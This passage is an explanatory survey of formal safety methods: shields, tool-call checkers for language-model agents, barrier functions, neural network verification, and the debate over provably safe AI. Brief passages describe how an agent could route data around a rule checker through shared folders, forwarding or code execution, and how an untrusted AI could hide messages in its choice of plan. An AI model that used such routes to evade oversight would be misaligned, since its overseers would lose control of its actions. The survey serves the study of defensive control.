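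2B(gap − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

Here v is the robot's speed, a the acceleration it proposes, B its braking rate and T the time until its next decision. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and decides every half second. If it proposes to keep its speed, it may travel 1 metre before the next decision and another metre while braking, so the gap must exceed 2 metres plus ε. With a detector accurate to 30 centimetres, ε is 0.3 metres and the gap must exceed 2.3 metres.

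With this rule, the agents reached no unsafe state in any of four simulated environments. However, the images were simple, and a fixed margin covers only errors of position. If the detector misses a person altogether, the shield has no position to apply the margin to, and it lets the robot drive on. If the detector misses one person in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one miss over 1,000 encounters is 63%, even though the shield has been proved never to allow an unsafe action when its inputs are within the margin. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

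### Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and developers applied the same idea to agents built on language models. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, send an email or run a program. A checker between the model and its tools can compare each call with a set of rules and block any call that breaks one.

Some rules concern a single call, such as "never delete anything outside the project folder", while others also depend on earlier calls. For example, a rule might forbid an office assistant from sending email outside the company after it has read a customer record. An automaton for this rule starts in one state, moves to a second when the assistant first reads a customer record, and has a third state for errors. In the second state, the checker blocks every email to an outside address.

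This is easier than shielding a water tank, because the checker can always refuse a call, and refusing never breaks a rule that only forbids things. Every state except the error state is therefore in the winning region, and the engineers need no model of the environment. If every call passes through the checker and the checker works correctly, no forbidden call takes place, even if the model misinterprets its task or reads a document containing hidden malicious instructions. A rule that requires an action is harder to enforce, because the checker cannot satisfy "send the report by noon" by refusing calls.

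The guarantee covers which calls the agent makes, but not their effects. The assistant could copy the customer record into a shared folder that outsiders can open, or email it to a colleague whose messages are automatically forwarded to a private account. Either way, the data leave the company without a forbidden call. The engineers could add a rule for each of these routes, but to show that no other routes remain, they would need a model of what every tool does and how the tools' effects combine.

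Rules about content raise the problem of perception again. A program can check exactly whether an address belongs to the company, but deciding whether a paragraph contains confidential information usually takes a classifier, which can be wrong. Strict rules also block useful work. The assistant in the example could not send a customer their own invoice after looking up their record.

Tools that run code are the hardest to control in this way. The checker may treat running a program as one permitted call, but the program can do anything its permissions on the computer allow, including sending an email without using the email tool.

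## Invariant sets, barrier functions and the verification of neural policies

A computer can check the 602 states of the water tank's game one by one. A vehicle's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so proving that it will never hit anything requires a different method. In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer physical systems, engineers look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system, suitably controlled, never leaves once inside. The set must also contain no unsafe state. If they can show that the system cannot leave the set in a single step, or at any instant if time is continuous, then a system that starts in the set stays safe forever.

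### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at speed v, is a distance d away, and can brake at up to b. The vehicle has not collided in any state with d above zero, but these states do not form an invariant set. A vehicle 6 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 metres per second with b = 5 metres per second squared, will hit the wall at about 6.3 metres per second even with full braking. For this reason, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish satisfying a constraint now from being safe.

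Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2b, so the vehicle can avoid the wall exactly when d ≥ v²/2b. Let

h = d − v²/2b,

the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Under full braking, d and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so h stays constant. A vehicle that starts with h at or above zero can therefore keep it there. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres.

If the brakes respond only after a delay ρ, during which the vehicle keeps its speed, the condition becomes d ≥ vρ + v²/2b. A delay of half a second raises the required distance to 15 metres. The safe following distance in RSS comes from the same calculation, with a moving car in place of the wall.

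Suppose the engineers assumed b = 5, but a wet floor reduces the real value to 4. The vehicle then needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it starts braking at 10 metres, as the proof allows, it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which disturbances leave a larger, relaxed version of the set invariant. Here h can fall to −2.5 metres during a stop from 10 metres per second, so the engineers can restore safety by treating the wall as 2.5 metres closer. To choose that margin, they must know how weak the brakes can get and how fast the vehicle can go, since the shortfall from 20 metres per second would be 10 metres.

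### Barrier functions

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions, a system stays in the set where h ≥ 0 exactly when h never decreases on the boundary, where h = 0. The requirement on h applies only at the boundary, so a controller could drive at full speed up to it and then brake as hard as possible.

Control barrier functions extend the condition to the whole set. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it, h is a control barrier function if in every state some available input gives

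dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a constant α times h. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues also report a converse for closed and bounded sets: if any controller can keep the system inside, h meets the condition there for some α. The condition therefore does not rule out any set that could have been made invariant.

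A safety filter uses this condition to correct a learned policy as little as possible. If the policy proposes the input u_learned, the filter applies the input u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

When the input enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. For the vehicle, with u as its acceleration, dh/dt is −v(1 + u/b), so the constraint is

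u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With b = 5, α = 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 6 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the filter allows it at 30 metres, but at 16 metres the filter brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead. A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 2, it would still allow the acceleration at 16 metres.

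Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance d alone does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a filter cannot enforce the condition in such a case. Engineers can instead constrain a combination of distance and speed, for example by requiring the vehicle to stay at least one second from the wall, so that d ≥ v. But when the vehicle is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, keeping to this rule requires braking at 10 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that detect such conflicts in advance for systems with linear equations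 of motion.

Ames and colleagues describe a construction that accounts for the brakes' limits from the start. Engineers choose a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the smallest clearance the machine would have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the vehicle, this gives d − v²/2b again. For a complicated machine, engineers have to simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how the result changes with the starting state, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

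Barrier functions can also handle requirements that apply only at one moment. In a simulation by Ames and colleagues, a two-legged robot had to land each foot on a stepping stone. The researchers drew two circles and required the swinging foot to stay inside one and outside the other throughout the step, so that it could come down only on the stone.

### The largest safe set and cheaper alternatives

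A set built from a single manoeuvre may be smaller than necessary, because a vehicle that can also swerve is safe in some states where braking alone would fail. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states, much as the construction of a shield does, to find every state from which no control can prevent a violation. The remaining states form the largest invariant set in the safe region, which contains all the others, as *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains. The method can treat disturbances as an opponent trying to cause a violation.

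Standard solvers do this calculation on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the vehicle and 10²⁴ for a drone with 12 state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six state variables. Neural networks can approximate the solution without a grid, and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) mentions tests of neural barrier functions with up to 16 variables. But an approximation may be wrong in states that nobody tested, so it needs its own proof.

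Lyapunov methods are older and aim instead to prove that a system settles down. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which resembles energy in that it is zero at a resting point, is positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. In the terms Lamport introduced for programs, settling down is a liveness property and staying in a set is a safety property. A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. Because V decreases, a system that starts in a set of the form V ≤ c never leaves it, so it stays safe if the set contains no unsafe state.

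Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the system can never leave any of the smaller sets once it enters them. If V is a drone's distance from the centre of its arena, a drone that comes within one metre of the centre can never go further out than that again, even if the walls are five metres away. A barrier function lets it move freely between the walls.

### A simple controller in reserve

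The simplex architecture combines a learned controller with a simpler backup and a switch between them. The learned controller runs as long as the backup could still recover from the state the next action leads to. As with a shield, engineers only need to prove that the backup and the switch work, without proving anything about the learned controller.

Suppose the switch decides every half second, and the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared when the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second. By the next decision, the vehicle would have covered 5.25 metres and reached 11 metres per second, and it would need another 12.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore allows the action only if the wall is at least 17.35 metres away. Otherwise the backup takes over and brakes fully, whereas a barrier filter might only have reduced the acceleration.

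Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield for machines with unknown dynamics follows this pattern. Its guarantee holds no matter how many steps the engineers give the backup to return the machine to its invariant set, but that number affects how often the shield intervenes and how long each check takes.

The predictive safety filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe plan a new backup trajectory at each step, rather than fixing the manoeuvre in advance. Each trajectory must end in a small invariant set. The filter chooses the plan whose first input changes the policy's proposal least, and applies that input. This avoids computing a large safe set beforehand, but the machine must solve a planning problem while it moves.

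All these designs depend on the backup working in the conditions where it is needed. If the floor is wet, the switch to the backup happens too late because its estimate of the braking force is too high, and the backup then has to rely on those same brakes.

### Staying safe for ever under random disturbances

A safety guarantee for unlimited time requires at least one state where the risk is exactly zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* proves this for a broad class of physical systems. The next state must be a known, continuous function of the current state and a random disturbance, with the controller included in that function. The safe region must be closed and bounded. The disturbances must be drawn independently from one distribution on a known, closed and bounded set, with a positive probability of falling arbitrarily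 close to any point in that set.

Under these assumptions, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set the system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbances.

Suppose a drone's controller halves its distance from the centre of an arena every second, and a gust then moves it by up to 1 metre in either direction. If the walls are 2 metres from the centre, a drone that starts inside never goes past them, because even from 2 metres out the controller brings it to 1 metre, and the gust can push it back to 2 at most. If the walls are at 1.9 metres, five full-strength gusts in a row take it from the centre to 1.94 metres. Five gusts of nearly full strength also suffice, and such a run has a positive probability, so one will eventually occur. The chance of staying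 inside forever is therefore zero from every starting point, even though the drone may fly safely for weeks.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays there. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and let m be its maximum, which is positive by assumption. In a state where V = m, m is the average of V over the possible next states, with V counted as zero in unsafe states. None of these values exceeds m, so their average can equal m only if the next state almost surely has V = m too. The system therefore stays in states where V = m with probability one.

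If a single disturbance could take the system out of this set, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too. Together they have a positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. So the set is robust, and m must be 1. The best starting state is either perfectly safe or certain to fail eventually, though other states can have probabilities in between.

Engineers can compute a robust invariant set from the range of the disturbances without knowing how likely each one is. They can then use sampled disturbances to certify other states from which the system will probably reach the set safely. In one example, the robust set filled 10% of the safe region, and the states with a certified safety probability of at least 0.8 filled 43%. With about 1,500 samples, the method gave a lower bound of 0.94, at 99.9% confidence, on the probability that the system stays safe forever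 from one starting state. An earlier method's bound for the same state fell below 0.05 after 100 steps.

The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the disturbances. If even one gust in a billion is strong enough to blow the drone out of the arena from anywhere inside, the drone will eventually leave. The method used to compute these sets also requires polynomial equations of motion, which a system controlled by a standard neural network does not have. The largest example had six state variables.

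### Bounding a network's outputs

Filters and backups make it unnecessary to understand the learned policy. To run the policy without them, engineers have to prove something about the network itself, for example that its output stays within limits for every input in some region.

Suppose a robot is x metres to the right of the centre of an aisle, with x between −1 and 1. Its network has two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. One computes ReLU(x), the other ReLU(−x), and their sum sets how sharply the robot turns. The engineers want to prove that this sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this.

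Modern verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead. On this region ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives an upper bound of 1, which proves the claim. The lines work better than the ranges because they account for the fact that the two neurons cannot both reach their maximum at the same x.

In larger networks even these bounds can be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem, for example into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and bounds each part separately. It continues until it has proved the claim on every part or found an input that breaks it. This method is called branch and bound. In the worst case, k undecided ReLU neurons lead to 2^k parts.

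Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the current test problems for such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. These are some of the networks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 |
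| Classifying images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Certifying controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Stabilising a drone | 275 | 6 |

These are the sizes of the problems posed, and a tool scores only on those it settles within the time limit. The claims about image classifiers are also narrow. For the vision transformers, the tools must show that the network's classification of one particular image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range, which guarantees nothing about any other image. The transformers also had to be shrunk to two or three layers for this test, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

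### The network in the loop

To find out where the machine will go, engineers analyse the closed loop, because limits on the network's output alone do not show this. In the closed loop, the network's output changes the state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Engineers start with a set of possible initial states and compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach after one step. They repeat this up to the horizon and check that none of the sets overlaps with the unsafe states.

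Each set has to be simple enough to compute with, so it usually contains some states the machine cannot reach. These errors build up with each step. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. After ten such steps, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set, and it may overlap an obstacle that the machine would never touch.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend linear bounds and branch and bound to the whole loop. They tested their tool on 12 standard problems. The specification was false in four of these, and the tool certified six of the other eight. Certification took half a second for a cruise controller with six state variables over 50 steps, and 14 minutes for a navigation problem with four variables over 30 steps. None of the tools they compared could certify a quadrotor drone with 12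 variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables is not the only difficulty.

The six proofs cover at most 50 steps. The researchers approximated the continuous equations of motion with a model that moves in discrete steps, so the proofs do not rule out a collision between two steps.

### Certificates that one network learns and a verifier checks

An invariant set removes the limit on the horizon. Engineers can train a second network to represent a barrier or Lyapunov function, called a certificate, for the policy. A verifier then checks, over the whole region of interest, that the certificate is negative in every unsafe state and that whenever it is at least zero, it is still at least zero one step later. If both conditions hold, no trajectory that starts where the certificate is at least zero ever becomes unsafe, even though the verifier analyses only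 one step.

When a claim is false, the verifier returns a state where the claim fails. The engineers add this counterexample to the training data, retrain the certificate (and sometimes the policy), and check again. They do not have to trust the training, because a badly trained certificate fails the check. However, the process may never produce a valid certificate, even if the policy is safe.

For the vehicle, a network might first learn the rule d ≥ v. A verifier that looks one second ahead could return, as a counterexample, the state where the vehicle is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. After a second of full braking, the vehicle is 2.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 5 metres per second, which breaks the rule, but it then stops just in time. The certificate is therefore wrong, although the policy is safe in that state.

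In the competition, the networks for these problems are thousands of times smaller than the largest image classifier. The problems are harder in another way, because the claim must hold throughout a region of states rather than close to a single image. The 275-parameter drone problem also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof applies to this imitation, and engineers would still need to bound the imitation's error to conclude anything about a real drone.

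### Rounding errors

As Hatfield-Dodds warned, a proof about real numbers may not apply to a program that rounds. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results, so two processors that add in different orders can compute different outputs from the same network. If a verifier proves that an output stays below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99999999, the running program may still produce 1.

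Ladner and colleagues describe the trouble this caused in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and the judges could count both as right. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result no longer counted against tools that had proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference program that computes the outputs also rounds.

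Verifiers also round numbers, and their code may contain errors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak created the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its results, like those of any verifier, are proofs only if its code is correct.

Engineers can protect a proof against rounding by leaving a margin. If they can show that rounding changes a network's output by at most 0.001, then a proof that the exact output stays below 0.999 also proves that the computed output stays below 1. In a closed loop, they can treat the rounding error as another disturbance and look for a set that is invariant despite it.

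## World models, specifications and verifiers for general-purpose AI

Engineers can certify only controllers with a few thousand parameters and a handful of inputs. A general-purpose AI system has billions of parameters, and its answers can affect anyone who acts on them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that developers should still build such systems to provably satisfy human requirements, that AI would soon make this feasible, and that no other path guarantees control. A year later, both joined Dalrymple and colleagues in proposing guaranteed safe AI, a broader approach that also accepts bounds on probabilities.

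### The definition and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one that has a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier provides a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

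The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI or require that anyone understand it. The most common version is a shield on a much larger scale, in which the AI proposes a plan and a "gatekeeper" lets it through only if the verifier approves.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are the levels for world models and specifications:

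| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
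| 4 | Models verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete statement of everything people might want |

A high level isn't always possible. The specification "Never collide with anyone" can't hold in every possible world, because in some of them people throw themselves at robots. A specification such as "Whenever the sensor reads less than three metres, output 'brake'" can, because it concerns only the policy's inputs and outputs. The warehouse robot's guarantee uses a Level 3 specification and, if experts have checked its MDP, a Level 3 world model.

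Verifiers range from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. At Levels 6 and 7, the tests would eventually cover every input if they ran forever, and at Level 8 engineers also know how much remains uncovered when they stop. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, although their definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. With such a guarantee, nobody knows when to stop, which is also the weakness of learning algorithms that are certain to find the best policy eventually.

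Their eight examples vary greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program from C to Rust, where the specification is that both programs behave identically and the new one lacks certain security flaws. Another is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. They describe the world model for this example as a model of complex climate dynamics, but they don't show that anyone can build one.

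### Models that allow too much

Nobody can predict exactly how a person will walk through a warehouse. A probabilistic model needs a probability for each movement, and if those probabilities are wrong, the result may be wrong too. Engineers can avoid this problem with a nondeterministic model, which lists possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every listed behaviour.

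Suppose that, in the model, people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops within one second and 1 metre, during which a person can cover 2 metres. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, it will have stopped by the time the two could touch, however the person moves within that speed limit.

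This model is a sound over-approximation of human behaviour because it allows everything that real people do. It also allows unrealistic behaviour, such as workers walking backwards into machinery at full speed, but a proof that covers every behaviour in the model still covers the real ones. The model can also include random events. If the brakes fail once in a million stops, the verifier calculates the probability of a collision for each possible behaviour and reports the largest.

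Soundness still depends on people moving no faster than the model assumes, which here is 2 metres per second. If somebody runs at 3 metres per second, the robot needs 4 metres of clearance and has only 3. Caution also restricts the robot more as the horizon grows. After ten seconds a person could be anywhere within 20 metres, so a plan that must be safe for ten seconds without checking the aisle again would barely let the robot leave its dock.

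### A bound across competing world models

Another way to handle uncertainty is to keep several world models and update their probabilities as data arrive. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues use this approach to bound the probability that an action causes harm according to the true model, without knowing which model is true.

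Let w be the probability given to the true model at the start, and choose a tolerance δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's probability never falls below δw, however much data arrive. The reason is that 1 divided by this probability starts at 1/w and, averaged over the data that the true model generates, never rises above that. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) to δ. So the true model is almost certainly among those that still have a probability of at least δw, and

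P(harm under the true model) ≤ the largest P(harm under M) among models M with probability at least δw.

Suppose the warehouse robot considers entering a new aisle, and has three models of how forklift drivers behave there.

| Model | Current probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers always give way | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Drivers sometimes overlook the robot | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Drivers don't expect robots at all | 0.001 | 0.5 |

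The average probability of harm is about 0.0006, which would pass a limit of 0.001. But if each model started with a probability of at least 0.01 and δ is 0.05, every model whose probability is now above 0.0005 counts toward the bound. This includes the last model, so the bound is 0.5 and the robot must stay out. If the robot then watches the aisle from outside and makes an observation that is only a third as likely under the last model as under the others, that model's probability drops below the threshold and the bound falls to 0.001.

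Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this method fails if the true model isn't on the list. A longer list makes that less likely but leaves less initial probability for each model. If w is one in a million, the threshold falls to 0.00000005, and the robot has to take some very strange hypotheses into account. Dalrymple and colleagues add that exact Bayesian calculation is usually too slow. Neural networks can approximate it, but any error in the approximation carries over to the bound.

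### Biology and people

Critics doubt that anyone can build world models good enough to address the dangers that motivate the proposal. DNA synthesis is the usual test case. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He notes that biologists have not yet identified much of the RNA in the human body and that the calculation would involve quantum chemistry. Simulating a patient is out of reach. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

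Supporters answer that a model must be sound but need not be exact. A virus must enter cells to infect anyone, so it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it through the membrane of a human cell. A long list of checks on pairs of proteins would then replace the simulated patient. Because these checks over-approximate the danger, they would also reject some useful gene therapies.

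The answer shows how to make the problem smaller, but each check on a pair of proteins must also be sound. A program that predicts such interactions correctly 99.9% of the time gives only an estimate, and someone trying to get a dangerous sequence past it will look for one among its errors. DNA can also do harm without infecting anybody, for example by coding for a toxin. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If engineers define those pathogens by a list of sequences, the proof needs hardly any biology, but it gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

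Over-approximation works even less well for people's minds. We can easily set an upper bound on how fast a person walks, but nobody knows a comparable bound on what a person may do after reading a paragraph. A model that allowed every possible reaction would include a harmful one for nearly every text, so the gatekeeper would have to block nearly all texts. Some supporters accept this and say the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots.

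Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans must itself be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a gatekeeper needs a model that is right about every plan it approves, rather than only the one plan an attacker carries out. The AI's own knowledge may also exist only as network weights that no expert can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that there may sometimes be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

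### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, developers need to define what the AI should avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that Goodhart's law makes approximate definitions dangerous under strong optimisation. A developer could forbid a chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its network. Learning the definition from human choices is also difficult, because several different reward functions usually explain the same choices equally well, and even unlimited data would not be enough to identify the right one.

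Supporters therefore want to specify less. An operator of a power grid can forbid certain voltages and frequencies without defining harm. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts also helps. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in an image, but "the car does not touch a pedestrian" is a fairly clear condition on the car.

Hatfield-Dodds proposes a harder exercise in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of projects. The task is to write a world model and specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on both gene editing and biosecurity. The same techniques can serve defensive and dangerous work, so a rule about techniques will either stop useful research or let dangerous research through. The two kinds of work differ in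 what people later do with the results, which again raises the problem of modelling people.

### Checking outputs instead of weights

Hatfield-Dodds also considers network weights "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small language model has billions of parameters. The record of verification tools supports this. But the objection doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, which checks the plan and can ignore the network that produced it. In the same discussion as the laboratory exercise, Omohundro describes an arrangement in which the AI must write a program or control policy for the task and prove that it meets the safety requirements before the AI may act.

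The difficulty then becomes making the software useful. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and another commenter says the arrangement would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if developers had to apply it to every potentially dangerous use. Nobody has written a short program that drives through a city as well as a large network does, so for such tasks there may be no suitable program to verify.

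An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable plans, perhaps for another AI to read. If 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, the choice of one can carry 10 bits. Some supporters would therefore require a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single solution, but engineers could add a rule that leaves only one, such as "the shortest route, and among equals the first in alphabetical order". The proof must then show that no shorter safe route exists, which may be much harder than showing that one route is safe.

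### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model only restates the original problem, because engineers must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each failure would or would not happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because someone who reads "people walk at 2 metres per second or less" can object that people sometimes run, but they can't object to an assumption they can't see because it is buried in training data. However, an explicit assumption can be just as false as a hidden one, and the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends also makes assumptions explicit. A world model adds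 a calculation of what follows from those assumptions. The value of that calculation depends on how much of the danger comes from faulty reasoning rather than faulty premises.

Supporters also suggest guaranteeing safety for a short period and then verifying the system again. With the earlier error rate of 0.001 per step, a world model stays correct through ten steps with probability 0.99, but over a hundred such periods in a row the probability is again 0.37. Short periods help only if engineers check the model for errors between them, or if a monitor detects an error in time to hand control to a backup, as in the simplex architecture. A power grid may have such a backup, but it is unclear what action would restore safety after an AI has published something false and inflammatory.

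### A bet on a lock

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter, apparently Goldhaber, that by a set date nobody would have attempted it or the attempt would have failed.

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a lock design that rules out mechanical picking and at least three consistent copies have been made. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and pickers may study the lock beforehand. If such a lock exists, the bet runs for another year. The supporter wins if credible experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds. If it's unclear whether anyone made the lock, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, both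 give half their stakes to charity. Members of the team that runs the forum LessWrong settle disputes.

The supporter later put their chance of winning below 10%, because they had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and had seen none. No such lock appears to have been announced by early December 2026, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win within weeks. That would be weak evidence that a verified lock is impossible, because nobody seems to have seriously tried to make one. It would be stronger evidence against the expectation that the idea would quickly lead to such projects.

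Commenters in the discussion also asked whether a custom device would count as a lock pick, or whether a key-shaped object with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would. Omohundro replied that a security proof is always relative to a class of attackers. He suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker can learn nothing by feeling for the right position. An engineer could prove a great deal about such a design, but someone would first have to decide what attackers can do.

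### Proofs have become cheap

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI would do much of it. Critics doubted that this help would come soon enough. The optimists were right about proofs. The success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a set of competition problems that call for computer-checked proofs, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year around 2024. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automated program verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

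AI can also write programs together with proofs that they are correct. Tegmark gives success rates for this harder task of 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. People don't need to understand the proofs, because a small program can check them. Tegmark says one such checker is 300 lines of Python.

A checker can contain errors too. The forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* discusses a sham proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in a proof checker. Every reviewer, including the AI model Claude, could see that the proof was invalid. The post offers a bet that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. Running several independently written checkers would reduce this risk, which looks small compared with the doubts about world models.

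However, success in mathematics is poor evidence about those doubts. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. That statement is the entire specification, and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. It needs no world model because it is about numbers.

Cryptographic software comes closest to this situation, and AI-assisted verification has advanced quickly there. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that code in a library used by Windows implements a precise mathematical specification for all inputs that meet stated conditions. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, report a similar division of labour, in which tools translate production code into Lean, AI provers supply the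 proofs, and the specifications come from existing cryptographic specification libraries. Such libraries exist because cryptographers have long had to define exactly what their algorithms compute, but nobody has a comparable library for harm to people.

Suppose a verification project takes 100 days, 60 for the proofs and 40 for the specification and world model. If proving becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 40.6 days. Even if the proofs took no time, the project would be only two and a half times as fast. For a cryptographic algorithm with a published standard, the specification and world model might take 5 days instead of 40, so faster proving would speed up the project far more.

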